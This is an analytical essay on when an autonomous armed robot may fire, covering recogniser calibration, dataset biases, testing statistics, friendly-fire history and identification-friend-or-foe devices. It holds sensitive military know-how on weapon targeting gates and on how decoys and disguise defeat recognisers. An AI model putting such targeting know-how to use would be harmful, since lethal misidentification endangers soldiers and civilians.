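A single confidence score may also need correcting for context. George, Banerjee and Moore (2018), in *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, imagine a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. An operator who considers the location might correct the score to 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York.

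### Calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) gives the example that 70 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 70% are correct. A perfectly calibrated recogniser can still be inaccurate. One that gives every label a score of 60%, and is right 60% of the time, would be a poor basis for opening fire. If the scores are calibrated, the minimum score in a firing gate is the lowest probability of a correct label that the gate accepts.

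Raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* shows a network whose scores for "this image contains a vehicle" lie too close to 0 and 1. A formula fitted to images with known answers makes the scores less extreme. Such corrections generally assume that later images will resemble those used for the fit. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often fails when conditions change, and that the errors can vary with object type and size.

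A change in weather can also cause errors that recalibration does not correct. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment with foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the recogniser still located objects less accurately than in clear air. It also notes that a threshold set on images like the training images does not guarantee any particular rate of missed objects in new weather.

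A recogniser also does not normally give a score for the parts of an image where it has drawn no box. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* warns that recognisers are often overconfident that such areas are empty. An armed robot therefore cannot treat the lack of a box beside its target as evidence that nobody is standing there.

### Vehicles missing from the training images

A network may give a known label, with a high score, to a type of vehicle that was not in its training images. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, write that a network's outputs for known and unknown vehicles can look indistinguishable. The danger for a firing gate is that the network labels an ally's new personnel carrier or a farmer's tractor as an enemy vehicle.

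Flynn and colleagues try to make networks reject such vehicles, which engineers call confusers. During training, they show the network some vehicles without naming them, and adjust it so that its internal response to them is weak. The recogniser then gives no label to any object that produces a response below a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more confusers but also more real targets. The researchers test the method on further types of vehicle left out of training, to check that it works on vehicles new to the network.

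Gaps in the training images can cause the same kind of error even for known vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) studied this with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes that a moving aircraft collects. The images came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in 4 classes and 21 subclasses. Shaya trained networks on 30 types seen from two angles above the horizon and on the other 10 seen from only one of those angles. He then tested the networks at the angle missing for those 10.

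When the two angles were 45° apart, the networks labelled only 9.0% of the images of the 10 types correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30 types. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle. Shaya suggests that the networks had come to treat the look of the angle itself as a sign of the 30 types. They were right 68.6% of the time on those 30 types, so a test without the other 10 would have missed the problem.

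### Changed surroundings and viewpoint

A network may base its label on something other than the vehicle. Shaya trained and tested networks on MSTAR, a public set of American radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. The networks labelled 99.1% of the complete images correctly. He then blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. Networks trained and tested on these images were still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

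This result makes high scores on MSTAR hard to interpret. Ramirez and colleagues used images of the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 taken at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, and images of the other eight targets taken at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A model that could distinguish the two sites would already have narrowed down the possible targets, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that the separate collections may skew their results.

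Surroundings that help a network identify a vehicle in one place can cause errors in another. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from two simple scenes, a sandstone area and bare soil. The networks correctly labelled 96.8% of further images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from a factory, a town and a wood. Networks given images with everything but the vehicle blanked out labelled 30.8% correctly in the new scenes. A network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images reached only 16.8% there with the surroundings left in.

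Viewpoint had a similarly large effect. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that angle.

These figures come from radar on aircraft, so they do not give the error rates of a camera on a ground robot. But accuracy varies similarly on ordinary video. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose network on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. The labels were at the level of recognition, such as "armoured personnel carrier" or "military truck". Accuracy was 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, and the paper links the differences to video quality.

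Even finding and classifying objects can be hard in unfamiliar conditions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available recognisers on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The recognisers only had to find objects and label them "person" or "vehicle", yet the best scored 29.3% on a measure like the one Safdar and colleagues used.

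Strict scoring explains part of this result. A box counted only if it closely matched the correct one, and some boxes failed because they left out a tank's gun barrel. A robot might not need such a close match. None of the recognisers had been trained on military footage, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial.

### Weather, partial cover and deception

A vehicle's appearance in a thermal camera changes from hour to hour. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists causes including engine heat, thermal reflections, differences in how materials hold heat, and the weather of the preceding hours. A tank that has just stopped and the same tank at dawn can therefore give the recogniser quite different images.

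*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) simulated the way rain, snow and branches hide parts of a vehicle, using photographs of 18 military vehicle types, including the T-72, Leopard 2 and M1A2. One network labelled 81% of the clear photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points when wide grey bars hid about 80% of the image but left whole parts of the vehicle visible. It fell by about 60 points when thin streaks of artificial rain hid as much of the image and broke up the whole vehicle.

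Extra training does not necessarily help in bad weather. Van Woerden and colleagues trained the final layer of another network on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0%. Their figures imply that its average accuracy over all amounts of artificial snow rose only from about 30% to 32%. Anyone who tested the network only on clear photographs would have greatly overestimated the improvement in snow.

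A vehicle's appearance also changes when its turret turns, its doors open or its crew removes fuel tanks, as Camus and colleagues mention. An opponent can also alter a vehicle's appearance on purpose or set out decoys. A decoy that gets a permitted label draws fire, and a disguised vehicle may get the wrong label or none. Error rates from ordinary tests do not cover deception, because an opponent can look for cases in which a recogniser fails, while an ordinary test includes them only by chance. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists neglect of decoys, countermeasures and changes in enemy tactics among the reasons test results may not hold in operations.

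### What a test must show

Before anyone permits a robot to fire at will, they need to know how often its gate would open for a friendly vehicle. Alblas and colleagues point out that no test can cover every possible image, so testers have to estimate the rate from a sample. Suppose they present friendly vehicles in n independent trials and the gate never opens. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance that all n trials go well is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

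(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, testers can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean trials. If the gate opens wrongly once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4,700 trials to show the same rate.

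The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated views of one vehicle are not. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 3,000 images of a tank in 100 seconds, all on the same ground and in the same weather, so if the recogniser mislabels one image it will probably mislabel many others. Suppose testers record ten vehicles 300 times each. In the extreme case, in which all views of a vehicle succeed or fail together, they have run only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

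Similar images can also inflate a score if they are split between the training and test sets. Shaya calls radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions near-duplicates, and therefore did not divide them at random. Safdar and colleagues took their frames from one-minute videos of vehicles driving in a circle. Where they trained and tested at the same distances, some test frames may have been almost identical to training frames, which could account for part of the 99.6%.

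A robot that checks its gate 30 times a second has 300 chances to open it wrongly in ten seconds, so its error rate per encounter can be much higher than its error rate per image. Each trial should therefore cover a whole encounter with a vehicle, and testers should count it as a failure if the gate opens wrongly at any moment.

The bound also depends on the mix of vehicles. If 2,900 of the 3,000 clean trials used M60s and only 100 used T-62s, the upper bound for T-62s is about 3%, or 30 in 1,000. Each type that resembles a permitted target therefore needs enough trials of its own, and the developers should leave some of these types out of training. Running these trials is expensive, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* says data collection is often the main cost of developing a recogniser, because testers may have to rent a military range and foreign vehicles and pay drivers and ground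 crews. If the developers retrain the network or change a threshold after a failure, they have a different recogniser, and the earlier trials no longer support the bound.

Even a bound from 3,000 valid trials applies only to conditions like those of the test. Shaya proposes a simple safeguard for radar, where the system knows the angle of each image. It can compare that angle with those in the training images for each type of vehicle and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. An armed robot that measures the distance to its target could apply the same rule to range. A robot using the network that Safdar and colleagues trained at 1 to 2.5 km would then not be allowed to fire autonomously at 3 km.

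## Friend or enemy: what the four levels do not establish

Self and colleagues state that no acquisition level confirms which force a target belongs to. A recogniser that labelled every T-72 correctly could therefore still direct fire at a friendly one. Whether a tank's model indicates its allegiance depends on which forces on the battlefield use that model.

### The same model on both sides

During the Cold War, a weapon's type usually showed which side it belonged to. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, notes that NATO and Warsaw Pact forces each had their own alliance's weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Syrian troops on the American side had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, who also had the same French-made aircraft as the French. A robot permitted to fire at Soviet-built tanks could have labelled every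 tank correctly and still destroyed Syrian ones.

In Ukraine the overlap is much wider. Williams and Rands (2022), writing four days after Russia's invasion, reported that much of the equipment on the two sides was of the same type or design family. Aside from markings and national modifications, it was hard to tell one side's equipment from the other's, especially at the ranges of modern weapons. Western deliveries then added NATO-made vehicles to Ukraine's fleet. The US Army produced recognition cards showing these vehicles, and The Conversation reports that the cards were meant to help soldiers distinguish enemy equipment from friendly.

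Such cards work only while just one side has the vehicle. An army that captures a working tank can repaint it and use it against the side that lost it. In 1991 American crews destroyed three of their damaged M1A1 tanks so that the Iraqis could not use them.

Knowing the model does help when only one side owns it. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an American tank unit that had just destroyed two Iraqi T-55s when two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way. Radio reports indicated that all the neighbouring American unit's vehicles were still behind. But one gunner saw the hot wheels typical of American infantry fighting vehicles in his thermal sight and called on the others to hold fire. The vehicles were the neighbouring unit's scouts. If they had been Syrian T-55s, the thermal image would not have given the gunner this clue.

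### Rifles and uniforms

Correctly identifying a person on foot as armed does not establish whether they are an enemy, because friendly soldiers and policemen carry rifles too. The identification may also be wrong. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, describes a case from 15 May 2011, when American soldiers at an observation post in Afghanistan's Kunar Province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Attackers had struck the post every day of the previous week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back.

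The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged 6 to 17. The victims had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers' recent experience had shaped their judgement as much as anything they could see. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, rather than to fire that hit bystanders near a genuine target.

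A uniform is better evidence of allegiance, but its absence proves little. In Iraq in 2003, the Fedayeen Saddam, an irregular force, fought in civilian clothes. An enemy uniform also does not settle whether someone may be attacked, because the law that requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians also protects soldiers who have surrendered. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* describes a night in February 1991 when the crews of two Bradleys, American infantry fighting vehicles, stopped to round up about 20 Iraqi prisoners. A robot permitted to fire at anyone it identified as an "enemy soldier" could have fired at all of the prisoners.

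### Question-and-answer devices

Combat identification, the process of establishing allegiance, draws on knowledge of where friendly and enemy forces are and on evidence from the particular target. Question-and-answer devices provide evidence from the target. The shooter's device sends a coded signal to the target, and a device on a friendly vehicle sends back a coded reply. Aircraft have carried such devices since the Second World War, but in 1993 armies were only starting to develop them for ground vehicles.

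Both the question and the reply need encryption. Without it, an enemy could send false questions to make friendly vehicles reveal their positions, or send false replies to pass as a friend. An enemy could also record a genuine question and transmit it again, so armies have to change the codes often and get the new ones to every unit, including allied ones. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a country may hesitate to share its best equipment with a temporary ally. The devices are also of little use until nearly every friendly vehicle in the area has one.

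A valid reply is strong evidence that the target is friendly. A missing reply does not prove that the target is an enemy, because the target's device may be broken or have an outdated code, or the target may be an ally without a compatible device or a civilian vehicle such as a bus. *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999) reports that American testers classified a target that replied as friendly and one that did not as "unknown". A firing gate that treats a missing reply as proof of an enemy could allow a robot to fire on a friendly target because its device is broken.

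### Markings and beacons

Markings can identify friendly forces without requiring a reply. In the Gulf War, coalition vehicles carried an inverted V in tape or paint that showed up on infrared devices. Troops also used Budd Lights, small flashing infrared lamps that are invisible to the naked eye but clear through night-vision goggles. Anyone with similar goggles, which are cheap, can see the lamps too, but they did not show up in the thermal sights American crews used to aim their weapons. An enemy can also copy markings, such as the spray-painted signs on Russian vehicles and the fluorescent armbands on Ukrainian soldiers that Williams and Rands noted in the Ukraine war.

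Observers can also misread a marking. In France in 1944, American troops marked their own positions with yellow smoke, but the Royal Air Force used yellow smoke to mark its targets, so the troops drew more bombs when they burned more smoke.

Near Basra on 28 March 2003, the pilots of two American A-10 aircraft saw something orange on a convoy. They thought it might be the panels that marked friendly vehicles, and asked their controller whether any friendly forces were nearby. The controller said there were none. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find, and attacked. They killed one British soldier, wounded four and destroyed two vehicles. The convoy was correctly marked and the pilots had seen the markings, but they gave more weight to the word of the controller, who was mistaken about the convoy's position.

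### Shared position reports

Vehicles can find their own positions by satellite and report them over a radio network. Before the shooter fires, a computer calculates the target's location from the shooter's position and the target's range and direction, then checks whether any friendly vehicle has reported being there.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a match between a target's position and a friendly vehicle's reported position shows only that the friendly vehicle is somewhere near that spot. The system may be accurate only to within dozens of metres, so the friendly vehicle may be behind a clump of trees while an enemy is in the gunsight. The lack of a match, like a missing reply to an identification query, does not prove that the target is an enemy. A friendly vehicle's radio may have failed, or its last report may be out of date, since a vehicle travelling at 36 km/h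 moves 300 metres in half a minute.

People who rely on a shared picture of the battlefield also take on its errors. At Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, one company of US Marines crossed a bridge while another, under heavy fire, called for air support without knowing where the first company was. The A-10 pilots who responded were told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. They made at least eight attacks over about 20 minutes and killed at least 10 Marines.

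Jamming can cut off position reports entirely. Williams and Rands point out that both Russia and Ukraine can jam the satellite navigation and radio links that these reports depend on.

### Place and behaviour

When soldiers have no reply, marking or position report to identify a target, they infer its allegiance from where it is and what it is doing. A vehicle that comes from enemy territory, or cuts across the direction of the advance, is probably hostile. The inference fails when friendly troops are lost, returning from patrol or retreating.

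Kyiv Post reports a case of friendly fire at Opytne, near Donetsk airport in eastern Ukraine. Russian troops were leaving the village in disorder when other Russian forces took them for Ukrainians trying to recapture ground, and shelled them. A Ukrainian member of parliament put the toll at 27 dead and 34 wounded, and Russian military bloggers later confirmed the claim. The Russian forces mistook the men's movement towards their positions for an attack; they did not misidentify a vehicle.

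The two Bradleys that stopped for prisoners in 1991 had lost touch with their company and were about a kilometre inside a neighbouring brigade's sector. Iraqi soldiers fired rocket-propelled grenades at them, the Bradley gunners fired back, and nearby American tank crews thought the Bradleys were shooting at the tanks. The tank crews got permission to fire and destroyed both vehicles, killing one driver.

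Even incoming fire does not prove that the shooter is an enemy. On Guam in August 1944, two American battalions each fired a few mortar rounds to adjust their aim before nightfall. Some of each battalion's rounds landed near the other, and both mistook them for Japanese fire and shot back, eventually with tanks. They discovered the mistake partly because each asked the same artillery unit to shell the other.

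### Two rules for unknown targets

Combat identification therefore has three possible results: friendly, enemy and unknown. Air-defence units use the settings weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free, which *TC 3-22.9* also applies to riflemen. These settings differ mainly in what they allow against an unknown target.

| Target | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
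| Known to be friendly | No fire | No fire | No fire |
| Unknown | Fire only on order or in reply to an attack | No fire | Fire |
| Known to be an enemy | Fire only on order or in reply to an attack | Fire | Fire |

Suppose a robot's only means of identification is a question-and-answer device that gets a reply from 90% of friendly vehicles. Among 80 friendly, 15 enemy and 5 civilian vehicles, 28 do not reply: 8 friendly, 15 enemy and 5 civilian. Under weapons free, the robot may fire at all 28, although 13 of them are not enemies. Under weapons tight, it may fire at none of them, not even the 15 enemy vehicles, because weapons tight requires evidence that a target is an enemy and the device can only confirm friends.

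The Office of Technology Assessment explains the choice between the two rules by the consequences of each mistake. An aircraft carrier is so valuable that a single attacker getting through could be a disaster, so its defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can prove otherwise. Fighters defending a wide area can let an unknown aircraft pass because other defences lie behind them, so they wait for positive evidence that it is hostile.

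Tank crews tend towards the carrier's rule because the tank that shoots first has a large advantage, and a crew that hesitates may die. This argument is weaker for a robot because it has no crew on board, though nearby soldiers may still depend on the robot to shoot in time.

A second test can reduce the number of friendly vehicles at risk. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, a question-and-answer device fails to recognize 10% of friendly vehicles, and a separate system, which examines the target itself, wrongly classes 10% of them as hostile. If the robot fires only when both tests indicate an enemy, 1% of friendly vehicles are at risk (10% of 10%).

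That calculation assumes that the two tests fail independently, but battle damage could break a tank's reply device and change its appearance at the same time. The problem is worse when both sides use the same equipment. If both drive T-72s and the second system relies on the tank's model, it will class every friendly T-72 as hostile. The second test then adds no protection for those tanks, and the share at risk goes back up to 10%.

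### Deaths, casualties and incidents

Counts of friendly fire depend on how analysts define it, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no universally accepted definition. The broadest one covers anyone hurt by the weapon of someone else on their own side, even if the cause is a faulty shell. The US Army's narrower definition covers only fire on friendly troops or equipment mistaken for the enemy. The Office's study leaves out purely mechanical failures, but the official list for 1991 that it prints includes seven Marines who died when an American missile malfunctioned in flight.

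These are the American figures for the 1991 Gulf War:

| What is counted | Total in battle | From friendly fire | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 148 | 35 | 24% |
| Wounded | 467 | 72 | 15% |
| All casualties | 615 | 107 | 17% |

The widely quoted 24% therefore refers only to deaths. Leaving out the seven Marines as victims of a malfunction would lower it to 19%.

Garamone reports that 61% of the 1991 friendly-fire incidents were ground-to-ground and 36% air-to-ground. The Office of Technology Assessment lists 28 incidents, of which 16 (57%) were ground-to-ground, including the deliberate destruction of the three damaged tanks. Those 16 account for 24 of the 35 deaths (69%) and 57 of the 72 wounded (79%). The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned attributes almost three-quarters of incidents in earlier 20th-century wars to aircraft and artillery. The Gulf War was unusual in how many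 incidents involved tanks and other weapons whose crews could see what they were shooting at. An armed robot would also fire at targets within its view.

CNA attributes 17% of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003 to friendly fire, or 19 of 109. That total is so small that it probably covers only deaths. If so, the comparable figure for 1991 is the 24% for deaths, not the 17% for all casualties.

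Salon (2009) obtained a far lower figure from the Army, which counted 24 friendly fire deaths among the 3,059 soldiers killed in Iraq since the 2003 invasion, or 0.78%. But that figure covers six years, mostly after the invasion, and it leaves out the Marines who died at Nasiriyah because it counts only Army deaths. Early counts can also be too low. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reports that the number of friendly fire deaths in the 1991 war rose from 10 to 35 as officials investigated cases they had first attributed to accidents or enemy fire.

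The percentage of deaths caused by friendly fire also depends on how dangerous the enemy is. In 1991, friendly fire killed 35 Americans, and 113 died in battle from other causes. If other causes had killed 1,000, the 35 deaths would have been about 3% of the total, with no change in how often Americans shot at each other.

### Why older figures were too low

Military writers long assumed that friendly fire caused about 2% of casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment calls this almost certainly too low, because every case with good data showed a much higher rate. Casualty forms had no entry for friendly fire, and in Vietnam clerks filed such cases under "misadventure" or "accidental self-destruction". Admitting a mistake could end a career, and often nobody knew that one had happened.

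Physical evidence sometimes revealed friendly fire that the participants had not recognised. American warships in the Second World War put dye in their shells, a different colour for each ship, so that gunners could tell their own splashes apart. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits marked with the green dye of another American cruiser. In 1991 the evidence was the radioactive trace that depleted uranium rounds leave around the hole, since American tanks fired such rounds and Iraqi tanks did not. According to the Department of Defense, most of the soldiers in the vehicles hit by these rounds had at first blamed Iraqi fire.

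Medical surveys gave better estimates. James Hopkins, a doctor with an American battalion on New Georgia and in Burma, recorded the cause of every casualty in his unit. By the Army's later, narrower definition, friendly fire caused 13% of the unit's deaths and 14% of its wounds. Autopsies from the island of Bougainville in 1944 attributed 24% of deaths to friendly fire. In a survey of casualties in Vietnam from 1967 to 1969, four types of weapon almost certainly used by American or allied forces accounted for 11% of casualties.

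These surveys covered particular units and campaigns, so they do not give a rate for a whole war. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests, based on them, that 15 to 20% may be normal. If so, the 1991 rate looks much less exceptional, though it was also higher because the enemy caused few losses.

### Misidentification, lost position and poor coordination

Better recognition software would prevent only some of these incidents. The Office of Technology Assessment reports an Army analysis of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam in which troops fired directly at targets. Poor coordination was the main cause in 45% of them, misidentification in 26% and inexperience in 19%, with the rest unexplained.

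The categories overlap because a mistaken shot is usually the last in a chain of errors. In France in July 1944, the commander of eight American tanks turned right instead of left at a junction and approached an American anti-tank company from the direction of the German lines. The company expected no friendly tanks on that road, and its gunners destroyed the first one. They misidentified it only because the tanks were lost and nobody had warned the gunners.

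A study by the research organisation RAND examined 83 mock battles fought with lasers at the Army's National Training Center in California and found 18 cases of friendly fire. Knowing where neighbouring units were would have prevented half of them, and knowing the positions of individual stray vehicles would have prevented another third. In the remaining sixth, friendly and enemy vehicles were so close together that only a device on the target could have shown which side it was on.

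The official list for 1991 has only a line or two on each of its 28 incidents. It gives incorrect identification as a factor in six, which together killed 11 people. It repeatedly mentions rain, smoke or darkness, and other incidents may have involved misidentification. Iraq had no Abrams tanks or Bradleys, so a gunner who had correctly identified either one would have known not to fire. The Gulf War record is therefore evidence of the harm done when crews fail to identify a vehicle, but it is little help in estimating how often a correct identification leads to friendly fire, because the Americans shared so few models with their enemy.

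The benefits claimed for different remedies cannot simply be added together either, because two remedies may each be credited with preventing the same incident. In one computer simulation of land combat, giving troops perfect knowledge of everyone's position eliminated friendly fire, and so did giving them perfect identification devices.

### Recent incidents and identification systems

Friendly fire remains common even among aircraft, which have had identification devices for decades. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after another American aircraft targeted it by mistake. In March of that year, Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Iran flies none of these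 models, so in the two cases from 2026, correctly identifying the model would have been enough to rule out an Iranian aircraft.

After the F-16 crash, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Anyone comparing future statistics with those of 1991 will need to check what the new term includes.

Footage that a Ukrainian officer posted in May 2022 shows a Russian tank firing at Russian positions from a few dozen metres away. The Ukrainian military attributed the error to poor communication between Russian units, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian tank fires at its own troops*. At that distance, a better camera would have made little difference. A newer problem is that units often shoot down small drones belonging to other units of their own army, because many systems for detecting and jamming drones cannot distinguish friendly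 drones from enemy ones, according to DefenseMirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine*.

Armies have tried to improve both identification devices and position reports. In the American trials that Garamone describes, the most promising system for ground vehicles was a question-and-answer device that worked through smoke, fog, dust and rain. The most promising system for aircraft attacking ground targets was a data link that showed pilots where friendly forces were.

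By 2022 both sides in Ukraine had digital maps that could show friendly positions. Ukraine's Hermes-C2 runs on a tablet and also shows known enemy positions, while Russia's ASUV TZ fits into armoured vehicles such as the BMP-2. Williams and Rands could not establish how widely Ukrainian forces used theirs. They expected jamming to push much of the coordination on the ground back to voice, by radio or mobile phone. A robot that relies only on digital reports to locate friendly units would then lose that information, while the soldiers around it could still talk to each other. Its firing gate needs a rule for when the reports stop, and the cautious rule is to treat every target as unknown and hold fire.

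## Choosing the level at which the robot may fire

The acquisition level required before an armed robot may fire should depend mostly on who else is in the area. Requiring a higher level protects friendly forces and civilians only if that level distinguishes them from the enemy. For example, a robot that may fire only on tracked vehicles would spare civilian cars but could still fire on a friendly tank.

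Suppose 100 vehicles come within a robot's range during a battle: 50 enemy tanks, 10 enemy trucks, 15 friendly tanks, 5 friendly trucks and 20 civilian cars. The trucks and cars all have wheels. The robot fires at every vehicle its gate permits. It labels every vehicle correctly except in the fourth row of the table, where the two sides have different models of tank and the recogniser mislabels 10% of each side's tanks as the other's.

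| Gate | Enemy vehicles fired at | Friendly | Civilian | Friendly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: anything | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Classification: tracked | 50 | 15 | 0 | 23% |
| Recognition: tank | 50 | 15 | 0 | 23% |
| Identification: enemy's model, sides differ | 45 | 1.5 | 0 | 3% |
| Identification: enemy's model, both sides use it | 50 | 15 | 0 | 23% |

The last column can mislead if read alone. The detection gate lets the robot fire at five more friendly vehicles than the "tracked" gate does, but its friendly share is lower because enemy trucks and civilian cars make the total larger.

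### Firing on detection

A robot allowed to fire at the detection level may fire at anything its sensors pick out as worth a closer look. In the example, these are all 100 vehicles, 40 of which are not enemy. A real robot would do worse because it would also fire at false alarms, wasting ammunition and revealing its position each time.

A pressure mine fires on about this much information. An anti-personnel mine explodes under a soldier, a farmer or a cow. An anti-tank mine needs far more weight, so a person on foot will usually not set it off, but a loaded bus can.

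The gate is defensible only where everything that moves is a legitimate target, such as a closed strip of ground that friendly troops and civilians cannot enter. Someone has to keep the strip closed while the robot is armed and switch the robot off before a patrol comes back through. Unlike a mine, a robot can drive out of the strip with its permission to fire still in force, so the gate needs a boundary as well as a level. If jamming prevents the robot from determining its own position, it should stop firing because it may be outside the boundary.

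Closing ground to one's own side also restricts tactics. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, fear of friendly fire already does this, and it is the main constraint on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area. A commander who lets a robot fire on detection accepts a similar limit on ground forces. Friendly units cannot chase a retreating enemy across the closed strip, or retreat across it themselves, until somebody has confirmed that the robot is off.

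### Firing on classification

If the gate permits fire only at tracked vehicles, the robot spares the 20 civilian cars and 5 friendly trucks, but also the 10 enemy trucks. It can still fire at the 15 friendly tanks, because they have tracks like the enemy's.

The choice of class matters as much as the level. A gate set to "wheeled" would permit fire at 35 vehicles, only 10 of which are enemy vehicles. A gate set to "human" would permit fire at every person in view, so it is no better than a detection gate.

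Firing at the "tracked" level is easiest to justify against an enemy armoured attack across open country, when all friendly tracked vehicles are known to be elsewhere. It is no longer justified once friendly armour counter-attacks over the same ground. It is also harder to justify near farms and building sites, because many bulldozers and excavators run on tracks.

*Technical and Tactical Opportunities for Revolutionary Advances in Rapidly Deployable Joint Ground* (Douglas, Schroeder and colleagues, 2001), part of a study for the US Army Science Board, sketches a swarm of cheap, disposable robots that would work with this kind of knowledge. Some would search for magnetic signatures and others for sound, exhaust or movement. The swarm could be used to deny an area to the enemy. A magnetic sensor can distinguish a large steel vehicle from a deer, but it could confuse a tank with a bus. Several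 of these sensors together might distinguish a tank from a bus, but not an enemy tank from a friendly one of the same type.

### Firing on recognition

In the example, every tracked vehicle present is a tank, so the robot would fire at the same 65 vehicles whether the required level was "tracked" or "tank". To reach the "tank" level, it would have to get closer or wait longer.

Recognition helps when some of the tracked vehicles are not tanks. If the five friendly trucks were tracked personnel carriers instead, a robot allowed to fire at any tracked vehicle could fire at 70 vehicles, 20 of them friendly (29%). Allowing it to fire only at tanks would reduce that to 15 friendly vehicles out of 65 (23%) and would also exclude bulldozers.

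A gate set to "tank or truck" can also widen the list of targets without endangering the civilians in the example. It permits fire at all 60 enemy vehicles, as detection does, but not at the 20 cars. It still permits fire at all 20 friendly vehicles, and it would be dangerous on a road that civilian trucks use.

A "tank" gate is easiest to justify when only the enemy has tanks in the area. Light infantry holding a pass against an armoured column may be in this position. Without the 15 friendly tanks in the example, the gate would expose no friendly vehicles, even with the same sensor and software. Its safety would then depend on which forces were present, and would end when a friendly tank company arrived.

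For people, recognition is a much weaker condition, and a farmer carrying a rake would pass the gate.

### Firing on identification

When the two sides use different tanks, identification cuts the number of friendly tanks exposed from 15 to 1.5, but the recogniser mistakes five enemy tanks for friendly ones. This reduction is the largest improvement in the table, and it depends entirely on the difference between the two tank models. If both sides use the same tank, even a recogniser that is always right exposes all 15 friendly tanks.

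Cases in between are common in coalitions. Suppose 5 of the 15 friendly tanks belong to an ally who uses the enemy's model. On average, the recogniser correctly labels 4.5 of these as that model, so the robot may fire at them, and mistakes one of the other ten for it. The robot then fires at 45 enemy and 5.5 friendly tanks, and the friendly share of the tanks fired at rises from 3% to 11%. A more accurate recogniser would label more of the ally's five tanks correctly, so the robot would fire at more of them.

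The 3% also applies only to this mix of vehicles. Suppose the same robot is still operating after 45 of the enemy tanks have been destroyed. On average, it would fire at 4.5 of the remaining five and 1.5 of the 15 friendly tanks, so one shot in four would be at a friendly tank, even though neither the gate nor the recogniser has changed. A gate that was acceptable at the start of a battle can therefore become unacceptable as enemy tanks are destroyed, so someone has to review it as the mix changes.

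An average of 1.5 also doesn't show how the mistakes are spread. If the recogniser errs independently on each tank, the chance that it gets all 15 friendly tanks right is 0.9^15, or 21%, so the robot will probably fire at one or more. But tanks in one company share the same mud, camouflage and weather, so the recogniser may get many of them wrong together. In the extreme case, it gets all 15 right nine times out of ten, and the tenth time the robot fires at the whole company. The average is still 1.5, but such failures are harder to find in testing and much worse when they happen.

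For people, an identification gate permits fire at anyone armed, including friendly soldiers and policemen.

### Adding a test of allegiance

The levels cannot separate friends from enemies who look alike, so the robot can combine a level with a separate test of allegiance. For instance, it could use the question-and-answer device from the earlier example, which gets a reply from 90% of friendly vehicles, and fire only at vehicles that do not reply.

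| Gate | Enemy vehicles fired at | Friendly | Civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, no reply | 60 | 2 | 20 |
| Tank, no reply | 50 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Enemy's model (sides differ), no reply | 45 | 0.15 | 0 |

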